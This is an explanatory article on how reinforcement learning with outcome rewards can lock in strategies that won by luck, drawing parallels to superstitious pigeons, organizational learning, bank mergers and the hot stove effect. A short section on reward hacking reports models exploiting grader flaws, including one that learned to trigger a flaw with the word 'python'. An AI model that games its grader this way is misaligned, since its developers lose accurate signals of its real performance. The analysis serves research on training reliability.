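# How reinforcement learning on noisy outcomes can lock in strategies that succeeded by chance

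## Outcome rewards, luck, and the argument for lock-in

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a grader returns a number called the reward, and a training rule adjusts the system so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes more common. Developers now use it on most language models that reason well, usually with rewards that a program can compute, such as whether the final answer matches an answer key or the code passes its tests. A reward that depends only on how an attempt ends is called an outcome reward.

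Outcome rewards are easy to obtain, but they measure the quality of an attempt only roughly. An attempt that succeeds largely by luck can earn the same reward as one that succeeds because it was good. This can lead to lock-in, where a poor strategy succeeds early by chance, training makes it more common, and the learner stops trying better ones. The mistake then persists, either permanently or for a very long time. Whether this happens depends on the details of the training loop.

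### The training loop

A policy is the learner's current set of probabilities over the actions it might take or the responses it might produce. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. On a maths problem, a rollout consists of some reasoning and an answer. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a database. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts the length of an agent's rollout at 10 to more than 100 turns, each with a model call and a response from the environment. A strategy is a recurring way of attempting a task, which the learner can use more or less often.

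Training repeats one cycle: take a prompt, sample several rollouts, score each, and shift the policy toward the ones that scored well. The rule for the shift is a policy gradient. A simple version reads:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. $G$ is the number of rollouts from the same prompt, and $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th of them. The current policy produces $\tau_i$ with probability $\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. The sign of the advantage $A_i$ determines whether the step makes the rollout more or less likely.

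A rollout's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which is often the average reward of its group. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) calculates advantages this way and then usually divides them by the group's standard deviation, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grading errors. When all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the model.

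In its usual form, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained about this in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A solution may include several wrong steps before it reaches the right answer, and training then reinforces those steps too. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw." *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for agents that search the web, where training discourages a good query if the episode fails and reinforces a wasted query if the episode succeeds by luck.

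### Three ways for a poor strategy to earn a reward

Sometimes conditions were favourable. An agent that never checks whether its database update went through will do fine on the runs where no update fails. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, a study of rollouts that share the same random faults, defines a measure of how much such draws matter. For a fixed task and a fixed policy, the luck share is the environment's part of the total variance in reward:

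$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}$$

The environment variance $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ measures how much the policy's average reward varies between random draws of the environment. The policy variance $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ is the variation that remains when that draw is fixed. Suppose half of all runs have an outage, and the policy succeeds 30% of the time with the outage and 90% without it. Overall it succeeds 60% of the time, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each of the two averages lies 0.3 from the overall one, so the environment variance is 0.3² = 0.09, and the luck share is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375. In Sakib's simulated back office, where each eligible tool call had a one-in-four chance of a fault, the luck share was similar before training, at 0.33 to 0.38, and rose to between 0.44 and 0.53 after 100 steps.

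Chance can affect outcomes even when the luck share is low, because the policy samples its actions at random. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, every run started from an identical state, yet one model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a standard set of software repairs and found that single-run scores could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. If the environment stays fixed, all of this variation counts as policy variance, so policy variance mixes real differences between strategies with sampling noise.

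A grading error can also reward a poor strategy. Graders can pass a bad attempt (a false positive) or fail a good one (a false negative). Sakib's luck share counts random errors of this sort as part of the environment. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of models that learned to program against incomplete tests, false positives made up 8.82% of the rewarded rollouts. An audit of 2,821 false-positive records found that slightly under half involved code that was actually wrong. The rest had other causes, such as defects in the stricter tests.

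The remaining way for a bad strategy to earn reward is by coincidence, when the environment behaves normally and the grader is right about the answer, but the strategy reaches that answer for a bad reason. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a model to turn sentences into small programs, with a reward whenever the program produced the right final scene. One sentence described a man with a yellow hat who steps to the left of a woman dressed in blue. A program that moves the person in the red shirt to position 1 also produces the right scene, because the man happens to wear a red shirt and position 1 happens to be left of the woman. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example gave the correct result, and almost none of them captured the meaning of the sentence. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that multiple-choice questions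 have the same weakness, because bad reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer when there are few wrong ones. The problem is also common in ordinary maths training. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning behind correct answers from three models, and it flagged 20% to 40% of them as flawed.

Repeating the same task will reveal luck that comes from the environment or from a grader that errs at random. But it will not reveal the luck in the red shirt example, because the shirt gives the right scene every time until the scene changes.

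### How often four tries mislead

Take two strategies. A succeeds 50% of the time and B succeeds 60% of the time, and a group of eight rollouts happens to contain four of each. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution:

| Successes out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.0625 | 0.2500 | 0.3750 | 0.2500 | 0.0625 |
| Strategy B | 0.0256 | 0.1536 | 0.3456 | 0.3456 | 0.1296 |

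A scores strictly higher when it gets some number of successes and B gets fewer:

$$0.25(0.0256) + 0.375(0.1792) + 0.25(0.5248) + 0.0625(0.8704) \approx 0.26$$

The figures in brackets are the chances that B gets fewer than one, two, three and four successes. The chance of a tie is the sum of the products down each column:

$$0.0625(0.0256) + 0.25(0.1536) + 0.375(0.3456) + 0.25(0.3456) + 0.0625(0.1296) \approx 0.26$$

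So the worse strategy wins about 26% of such groups, ties in another 26%, and loses the remaining 48%.

If A has $a$ successes and B has $b$, the group average is $(a+b)/8$, and the advantages of A's four rollouts add up to $(a-b)/2$. The mean of this sum is −0.2, so the update correctly favours B on average. But the standard deviation is 0.7, so the noise in a single group is several times larger than the signal. The noise averages out if the learner keeps trying both strategies equally. After 50 groups with the same even split, each strategy has 200 attempts, and the chance that A is still ahead has dropped to about 2%.

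The even split is the artificial part. Each update changes the policy, and the policy decides what the learner tries next.

### The four premises

The argument for lock-in starts from that feedback and needs four premises:

1. Chance can reward a poor strategy.
2. The update then makes that strategy more likely.
3. The learner therefore tries better alternatives less.
4. Later results do not undo the error.

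Guu and colleagues gave an early statement of the lock-in argument, describing the effect as "the rich get richer, and the poor get poorer." If the policy assigns the correct program a low probability, sampling will probably miss it, so training doesn't strengthen it and the next step will probably miss it too. Spurious programs are more numerous and usually turn up first, so training strengthens them instead.

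Each of the premises can fail.

A poor strategy can be rewarded often by chance only if it is not much worse than its rivals. If A succeeded 10% of the time instead of 50%, it would beat B in about 2% of groups. Most mistakes caused by luck therefore reduce performance only slightly. The exception is a strategy that, by coincidence, does nearly as well as the right one on the training problems but is useless elsewhere.

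An exact rollout almost never recurs, so a lucky success makes a strategy more likely only if the update carries over to similar rollouts. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a set of rollouts that updates strengthen or weaken together. On a set of maths problems, they found that solutions using the same method moved together much more than solutions using different ones. This supports the idea that a single update after a lucky success strengthens the whole strategy, but the case for a lasting effect over many updates is weaker. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that when the reward is a coin flip, the average update is exactly zero at any given policy, although individual updates are not. This is because every pattern of heads and tails is as likely as the opposite pattern, which pushes the policy the other way.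 A run of luck can still move the policy some distance, but later updates don't, on average, push it further in that direction.

The third premise is partly arithmetic, since probabilities sum to one and any gain for one strategy is a loss for the others. A fall from 50% to 45% hardly affects B, but if B is down to 10%, a group of eight rollouts contains no B 43% of the time, and at 1% the figure is 92%. Huang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about step size and rollout length, that GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate nearly all the probability on one strategy per problem. The surviving strategy need not be the worse one, and if it is B, the concentration is a success, at least on that problem.

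Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. It clearly holds in the extreme case that *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes, where a policy gives one wrong answer with full confidence, never samples the right one, and so gets no signal to change. How easily training reaches this state depends partly on the algorithm's committal rate, which is how fast an action's probability approaches 1 if the learner keeps sampling it.

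Short of that extreme, the best evidence comes from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), which trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game. A key normally opens a chest four times in five. In one game out of twenty, the lock has changed, so the key never works but a second tool does. After one failure, it is better to try the key again; after two, it is better to switch. When the models already switched fairly often, outcome rewards improved both decisions. Switching after one failure fell from 22% to 10%, and switching after two rose from 56% to 77%. Training did not lock in the key, even though it earned most of the rewards.

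The result reversed when the original training games rarely showed the switch. When it appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning cut its already small probability by a quarter to a half. More training often broke this apparent lock-in. A run can learn the switch from a group of rollouts only if at least one of them switches and wins, and runs had even odds of learning it once about 35 such groups were expected. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had seemed out of reach. The switch was rare by design, so the experiment tests what happens to a neglected alternative but not how often luck causes the neglect. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe.

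### How lock-in differs from reward hacking

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. The result can look the same as lock-in, because in both cases training has made a bad strategy dominant. But a hack earns its reward reliably and would keep earning it over a thousand more trials. A strategy that became dominant by luck would lose that position after enough fair comparisons, and it stays dominant because the learner stops making them. More exploration therefore helps against lock-in, but with reward hacking it may only help the learner find the hack.

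How reliably a grader flaw produces reward strongly affects whether a model learns to exploit it. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the model could trigger a grader flaw with the word "python". The model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

The term reward hacking is used loosely, and a success that came about by coincidence may or may not count. *ContextRL* (2026) applies it to a physics answer that a model got right after mistaking two repelling magnets for attracting ones. A single answer like that is luck, but a habit of bad reasoning that repeatedly earns reward is much closer to a hack. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) varied how reliably such a habit was rewarded, training agents on prompts with an irrelevant cue that tended to appear when a search tool was useful. When the cue matched the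 task in 80% or more of the training examples, the agents learned to search whenever they saw it, even for maths problems. At 70% or below, the habit largely vanished. Above the 80% threshold, further training on the same data gives the agent little reason to drop the cue, and changing that would take examples where the cue misleads.

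## Superstitious learning in animals and organizations

The agents that learned to search on an irrelevant cue were following a real pattern in their training data. Psychologists have also studied learners whose actions have no effect on the reward, so that any apparent link between the two is pure coincidence.

### Skinner's pigeons

The psychologist B. F. Skinner reported the classic experiment in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He kept pigeons hungry, at 75% of their normal weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an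 upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor.

Skinner attributed the behavior to accidental reinforcement. The bird happens to be doing something when the food arrives, so it does it more often. If the next feeding comes soon, the bird is probably doing the same thing again, which strengthens the habit and makes another coincidence more likely. The argument for lock-in relies on this feedback. Short intervals worked best because every unrewarded repetition weakens the habit a little. But once a habit was established, Skinner could stretch the interval to as much as two minutes without weakening it.

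The habits could last a long time. One bird had learned to hop from its right foot to its left, and after the food stopped, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it quit. When the food resumed, the bird began hopping again. After Skinner extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the food, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never hopped again.

These birds wasted only a little effort on their rituals, because the food came on schedule whatever they did and there was no better way to get it. The experiment may show how coincidence starts a habit, but it can't show that a learner would keep the habit when another behavior brought a larger reward.

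Even how the habits started is in dispute. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the work and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons got free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Early in each interval, when no food was due, a bird might turn, flap its wings or peck at the floor. As feeding time approached, it usually settled on one activity and kept it up until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, all four birds ended up pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

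In the first few sessions, three of the four pigeons mostly held their heads in the feeder opening, and the food happened to arrive during this behaviour more often than during any other. By Skinner's account the habit should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and was replaced by pecking, which is how pigeons eat. One bird switched to pecking between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in the earlier ones. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the time since the last feeding had become a signal for food, and that the birds responded to the signal much as they would to food itself.

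They did not think this covered every case. One of their own birds had kept its head in the feeder throughout its first schedule, and other laboratories had seen habits unrelated to pecking persist. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) still listed both accounts as the main explanations of superstition in pigeons. Skinner stood by his observation in *Upon Further Reflection*, writing that he had repeated it many times and that the form of each ritual was unpredictable.

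If chance picks the habit, different birds should end up with different habits, but if the habit comes from the way pigeons respond to food, the birds should end up with similar ones. Staddon and Simmelhag's birds behaved alike just before feeding but differed in what they did earlier, when food was too far off to reward it. The best evidence for Skinner's explanation is the hopping bird, which hopped right up to the moment of feeding and later picked up a different habit on the same schedule. Similarly, if every training run of a model produces the same odd habit, luck is probably not the cause.

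### Organizations in good times and bad

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, applied the idea to organizations. In their account, an organization stores the lessons of experience in routines, which include strategies and shared beliefs as well as written procedures. It uses a routine more after meeting a target and less after missing one. They call learning superstitious when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which outcomes. Argyris and Schön give the example of managers who credit a new policy for a rise in profits that a better market caused.

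Very good times produce this kind of learning because almost any routine succeeds. Suppose that in a boom an inferior routine meets its target 95% of the time. A firm that tries it first has about a 60% chance of ten straight successes, easily enough to make the routine standard practice. The firm's early, fairly arbitrary choices then determine what it does later. In very bad times, by contrast, even a good routine may work only 10% of the time. It then has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, which would lead the firm to drop it. Levitt and March describe firms in this position as changing routines often in a fruitless search for one that works.

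How much harm this does depends on the target. A firm with a low, fixed target takes every success in a boom as confirmation that its strategy works. GRPO avoids this because a group of rollouts that all succeed leaves the model unchanged. But Levitt and March point out that if a target follows performance too closely, landing above or below it is almost a matter of chance.

Unlike a lone pigeon, new members of an organization inherit a routine without the history behind it, so they may not know how little evidence originally supported it. *Behavior and illusions*, which reports an experiment in which new participants gradually replaced old ones, suggests that this matters. Superstitious behaviour was temporary or declined among people who worked alone, but it persisted among people who could watch others doing it.

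### Competency traps

Levitt and March also describe a different way to get stuck, the competency trap. An organization does well enough with an inferior procedure, so it keeps using that procedure and gets better at it. It never gets enough practice with the superior procedure to make switching worthwhile. Their examples include the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine.

A team can fall into a competency trap even when it reads its results correctly. Suppose it scores 70 with its old software and 50 with new software, but would score 90 with the new software after six months of practice. The old software is better for the team today, and repeating the comparison would confirm that. More trials can expose a superstition, but to escape a competency trap the team has to practise with the new software before comparing the two. Similarly, if a language model executes a good strategy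 badly, accurate rewards could steer training away from that strategy.

Levitt and March say that the risk of locking in an inferior routine grows when an organization chooses quickly between routines and shrinks when it improves quickly at a new one. The old routine is also less likely to survive if the new one has sufficiently greater potential. Even so, a nearly chance event can decide which routine gets the early practice.

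### Confidence and experience in bank mergers

Mergers are a good place to look for superstitious learning because firms make few of them and have trouble judging how well they went. In *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, Zollo (2009) studied mergers between US banks and found that the more highly managers rated the success of their earlier deals, the worse the next one did. An earlier version, *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005), describes the data in detail.

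In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest US bank holding companies. Of the 164 that had made acquisitions since 1985 and were still independent, 51 replied. He used the 29 that gave complete answers and had made at least five acquisitions, which supplied 167 deals from 1986 to 1995. A senior manager at each bank rated its acquisitions from −2 ("many problems") to 2 ("great"), and Zollo measured perceived success as the share of earlier deals rated 1 or 2. He measured the actual result of each new deal by the buyer's stock return over the next 36 months, relative to companies of similar size and market value for their assets.

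The correlation between a deal's rating and the return that followed it was 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Higher perceived success in earlier deals, however, was associated with a worse result in the next one. After controls for features such as the size of the buyer and the quality of the target, the three-year return was about 21 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of perceived success.

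Overconfidence is only one possible reason. An unusually good run tends to be followed by more ordinary results, and managers who think their last deals went badly may try harder on the next. Zollo therefore checked whether the relation changed with experience. He reasoned that confidence grows with every deal while real understanding may not, so the problem should be worst at banks with many apparent successes behind them. In his full model, the change in return that goes with one standard deviation more perceived success is:

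$$-0.14 - 0.18E + 0.19C + 0.14H$$

$E$ is the number of acquisitions the bank had already made. $C$ is the number of tools it had developed for handling mergers, such as checklists, manuals and staffing models, and $H$ measures how much its earlier targets had differed in profitability. All three are in standard deviations above the average.

For a bank with average experience, tools and variety, the figure is −0.14, or 14 percentage points. One standard deviation more experience takes it to −0.32. If the same bank also has one standard deviation more tools, the figure returns to −0.13. For a bank with average experience and an average number of tools, one standard deviation more variety brings the figure to zero. Zollo's explanation is that writing a manual or a review forces managers to spell out what they think caused what, which exposes weak reasoning. Varied deals make it harder to assume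 that the usual routine will fit the next one.

A study of chief executives by the finance professors Matt Billett and Yiming Qian provides some support for the overconfidence explanation. According to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*, they concluded that executives take too much credit for a successful acquisition and then make more deals, which are more likely to lose money for shareholders.

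Zollo's data are observational, so they can't show that confidence caused the bad deals or that the manuals prevented any. A well-run bank might both write manuals and buy sensibly, and a bank that has made many deals may have run out of good targets. Zollo inferred confidence from the managers' ratings instead of measuring it. The managers gave those ratings in 1996, when they already knew the results of many later deals, so the ratings may not match what they believed at the time. The banks made about six deals each in a decade, and returns were measured over the three years after each deal, so many of the returns cover the same months of the same stock and the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. The results held up when Zollo added separate terms for the most active buyers, but those terms don't correct for hindsight in the ratings or for the banks choosing whether to write manuals.

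### Belief or habit

Zollo's account depends on managers holding a false belief about their own skill. Whether Skinner's pigeons believed anything is much less clear, and he wrote only that the bird behaves "as if" its actions brought the food. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* instead treats superstitions as "first and foremost, beliefs", which a person can hold without ever acting on them. Levitt and March's definition also seems to require some kind of belief, since it refers to how learning feels.

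Behaviour can persist even when it reduces reward. Staddon and Simmelhag describe a 1969 experiment in which a light came on shortly before pigeons were fed, but pecking the light turned it off and cancelled the food. The pigeons kept pecking, so a belief that pecking brings food is a poor description of what drove them. People can act similarly. In *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement*, choosing an option made it less likely to be rewarded next time, yet participants settled into stable preferences. A reinforcement learning algorithm tuned for the task did not reproduce their choices, so some human superstition may have little to do with reward.

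Reinforcing a habit is enough to lock it in, because policy gradient methods don't need to estimate what an action causes. A model could even keep using a strategy that it describes as useless.

### When a false alarm is worth the cost

A sensible rule can also produce superstition. *Evolutionary Reasons For Believing In Luck* (Mills, 2011) describes a model by Foster and Kokko in which a mouse hears a rustle in the grass that could be a cat or the wind. If $p$ is the chance of a cat, $L$ the loss from being caught and $c$ the loss from hiding, the mouse should hide whenever $pL > c$. If being caught is 100 times as bad as hiding and the chance of a cat is 2%, a mouse that always hides does so unnecessarily 98 times out of 100, but on average it loses half as much as a mouse that never hides.

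The mouse may be right about the odds. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tested this kind of trade-off with a model and an experiment. When one kind of error was more harmful than the other, the less harmful kind became more common and the more harmful kind became rarer. This pattern can look like superstition even if nobody's beliefs are distorted.

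Mills also reports a model by Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt in which the learner repeatedly chooses between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one. Someone who starts out believing in a lucky charm will probably stop believing after enough trials, but a sceptic may happen to see enough good results to start. Superstition seems to depend more on a lack of information than on an inability to reason about cause. The psychologist Peter Killeen found that pigeons were about as good as people at judging whether their own action or chance had produced an event.

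This defence of superstition is weaker for a model in training. A mouse that tests whether the rustle is a cat may die, whereas a failed rollout usually wastes some computing time. Training can therefore involve far more experiments than an animal can safely run, provided the policy still tries the alternatives.

### A superstition in a video game

*"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) is an early paper that applies the word to deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward. It describes five agents trained on a game called *Invest*, in which the player collects coins and can hand them to three bankers who pay back more after a delay. All five learned to invest with the green banker, run to a corner at the far right of the board, wait there for the payout and run back to invest again. They would have earned more by waiting next to the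 banker.

The agents also ignored the red banker, who offered about twice as much profit per unit of time. Early in training, when they moved at random, they had invested with all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. But an investment costs coins immediately and pays out after a delay, so the agents learned to avoid the bankers. They later returned only to the green one, whose delay was shortest. Delayed reward, rather than bad luck, led them to abandon the better option.

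Bontrager and colleagues suspected that the trip to the corner began by chance, when an agent wandered off after investing and was in the corner when the money arrived. The agent then had little reason to change because the money kept coming. They also noticed that the run took about as long as the green banker's delay, so reaching the corner predicted the payout without causing it. Every agent learned the detour, probably because of the size of the board. The agents differed only in whether they waited in the top corner or the bottom one, which luck may have decided.

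## Learning from very few cases, and why bad luck can last longer than good luck

A game-playing agent can make thousands of attempts, but an organization may have to learn from a single merger, or from an accident that hasn't happened yet. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) argue that an organization can try to get more information out of the event it experienced, or imagine ones it hasn't experienced.

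### Getting more out of one event

A company that buys one rival will see only one final outcome, but it can learn sooner from how each step went, such as valuing the rival, agreeing a price and merging the two payrolls. It can also collect several interpretations of the purchase. The finance department may think the price was too high, while the sales department thinks the two teams never got along. March and colleagues add that experience can change what an organization wants. The company might discover that it dislikes running a foreign business, however profitable.

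All this detail still comes from one event, so the same luck affects every observation. If the market boomed in the year of the purchase, every department's figures will look good.

Imagined events can add to the sample. A near-history is an event that almost happened, such as a collision between two aircraft that passed dangerously close. An airline that has had no fatal crash in ten years may have had hundreds of these near misses. A hypothetical history is further from the record, such as a simulation of the same encounter in fog. Its value depends on the simulation's assumptions, because there is no real outcome to check them against.

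March and colleagues judge learning from very few cases by its reliability and validity. Learning is reliable if it produces an understanding that is public, stable and shared, and valid if it helps the organization understand, predict and control what happens. An organization can have one without the other, for example when a whole company agrees on the wrong explanation, or when one engineer has the right explanation but convinces nobody. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* (Rerup and Zbaracki, 2021) follows four parties that drew lessons from the sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in 1994. Some of the new knowledge was both valid and reliable, but more often it was only partly so. Rerup and Zbaracki don't regard this as a simple failure, because the parties paid attention to different aspects of the disaster.

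A vivid story can take the place of evidence. Organizations concentrate on critical incidents, and March and colleagues say an incident may become critical because it changed the course of events, because it changed what people believed, or because it makes a powerful metaphor. An incident can do any of these without being typical. The story of a founder who bet the company and won is easy to repeat, but it is almost no evidence of how often such bets succeed. Retelling it spreads the lesson without making it more valid. March and colleagues accept that the methods they describe guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge. AI agents that write themselves a lesson after a single task face the same difficulty.

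### Near misses that look like successes

People can draw opposite lessons when two aircraft almost collide. The event shows that the danger was real, but it may also show that the safety system worked. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure, and argue that organizations find near misses harder to learn from than obvious failures.

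Students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got about the same ratings as the successful one, and both were rated much higher than the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't, because the risk felt lower to them.

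Some drop in the estimated risk can be reasonable. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a certain fault destroys a rocket 10% of the time or 50% of the time, so they estimate the risk at 30%. If a rocket with the fault survives one launch, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to about 24%, which is still very dangerous. The mistake is to record the launch as a plain success and forget that the fault occurred. Madsen, Tinsley and Dillon-Merrill (2021), in *Don't sweat the small stuff?*, class this kind of learning as superstitious. Outcome rewards also count a narrow escape as a plain success.

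### How many trials a fair comparison takes

Even a perfectly recorded outcome carries little information about a success rate. Suppose someone wants to tell a strategy that succeeds 55% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time. A common standard allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level), and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists (the power). The number of trials needed for each strategy is approximately:

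$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.4975}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. The gap between the rates matters most because the formula squares it. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 385 trials of each, and telling 90% from 50% takes about 17. A bank that made six acquisitions a decade, like those in Zollo's study, would need 2,600 years to make 1,560.

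A training run can produce that many rollouts quickly. But the formula assumes someone fixes the number of trials in advance and carries them all out. Most learners decide what to try next by looking at the results so far, which introduces a separate bias.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but it won't jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, developed this observation into a theory of learning. A learner that repeats what has worked keeps choosing the options it overestimates, and further results lower those estimates. But if it underestimates an option, it stops choosing it and gets no results that could raise the estimate.

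Consider a learner that can always take a safe option worth 0. It tries a risky option first and drops it permanently once its average payoff becomes negative. The risky option may be a good one or a bad one:

| | Good risky option | Bad risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, equally likely | +3 or −1 | +1 or −3 |
| Average payoff | +1 | −1 |
| Chance of being dropped after the first try | 50% | 50% |
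| Chance of being dropped eventually | 54% | 100% |

The first try is misleading half the time for both options. If the good option pays −1 on the first try, the learner abandons it and never finds out that it was worth having. If the bad option pays +1 at first, the learner tries it again. A payoff of −3 on the second try would bring the total to −2, and the learner would drop it. After ten tries, only about 2% of learners would still be using the bad option.

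The 54% comes from a short calculation. Let $q$ be the chance that the good option's running total ever falls one point below its starting level, which is when the learner gives up. Half the time this happens immediately. Otherwise the total rises by three and must then fall by four, one point at a time, so:

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}q^4, \qquad q \approx 0.544$$

Nearly all the wrong rejections therefore happen on the first try. If the good option yields +3 on that try, the learner has only about a 9% chance of ever dropping it.

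A learner that starts with the bad option loses about 2.4 points in total before giving it up, while one that wrongly rejects the good option misses out on an average of one point in every later round.

Denrell and March used a more gradual rule than this. Each option has an attractiveness score $q_t$ between 0 and 1, which now stands for the learner's preference and not for the probability above. After the learner chooses an option, its score changes by a fixed fraction $\phi$ of the remaining distance:

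$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \phi(1-q_t) \ \text{ after a success}, \qquad q_{t+1} = (1-\phi)\,q_t \ \text{ after a failure}$$

The learner is more likely to choose options with higher scores, and it updates only the score of the option it chooses. This selective updating produces the hot stove effect, because a low score can't recover until the learner chooses that option again.

Their main result is that such learning is biased against risky and novel options. Risky options produce more bad early results than safe ones with the same average. Novel options may do badly at first for lack of practice, as in a competency trap. A firm may therefore look cautious or resistant to change when it has no dislike of risk and is only repeating what worked. Competition can have the same effect across a population, because it removes firms with bad early results, along with practices that might have succeeded later.

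Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias, because the learner reacts less strongly to each failure. But such a learner is also more likely to keep choosing options that really are poor.

### Fewer tries are enough to cause the bias

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes the learner try an option less often, rather than abandon it. In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative.

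Suppose the first two tries average +1. They add up to 2, and the next ten add nothing on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, only one more try follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the bad start keeps far more of its weight. Across all learners the expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of them end up with a negative one. The general formula for this case is:

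$$\text{bias} = -\,\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

The learner makes $k$ tries at first, then $h$ more after a good start or $l$ more after a bad one. The bias is proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the payoffs. If the learner instead tries disappointing options more, so that $l$ is larger than $h$, the bias becomes positive. In every case the bias fades as the number of tries grows, but the learner may take a long time to make those tries if an option looks bad early.

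Better statistical methods only partly solve the problem. Denrell also considers learners that use Bayes' rule and know how variable the payoffs are. Their beliefs are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option. In one simulation, half the options had a positive true value, yet about 58% of learners finished with a negative estimate. The average is still right because the pessimists have seen less data and hold milder beliefs, so fewer but more confident optimists balance them out.

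The effect can also build up across people. If diners avoid a restaurant with bad early reviews, few will write the new reviews that could correct its rating. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this the collective hot stove effect.

Experiments with people show a weaker and less consistent version of the pattern. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009), 42 students in Japan chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points, and the other gave 4 points with an 80% chance and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2. The students saw only the result of the button they pressed. They chose the button with the higher average 48% of the time, compared with 63% in earlier experiments by Barron and Erev with the same payoffs.

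People also tend to rely on a few recent results, which favours the risky button because it beats the safe one in four rounds out of five. Fujikawa concluded that the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. Individual results varied enormously, however. Three students pressed the better button only once in 400 rounds, which is what the hot stove effect would produce if that press paid nothing, though the published figures don't show whether it did. Two others never pressed it, so bad luck can't explain their choice. Showing people what the other button would have paid removes the hot stove effect, because they keep learning about a button even when they don't press it.

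### Learning slowly from each result

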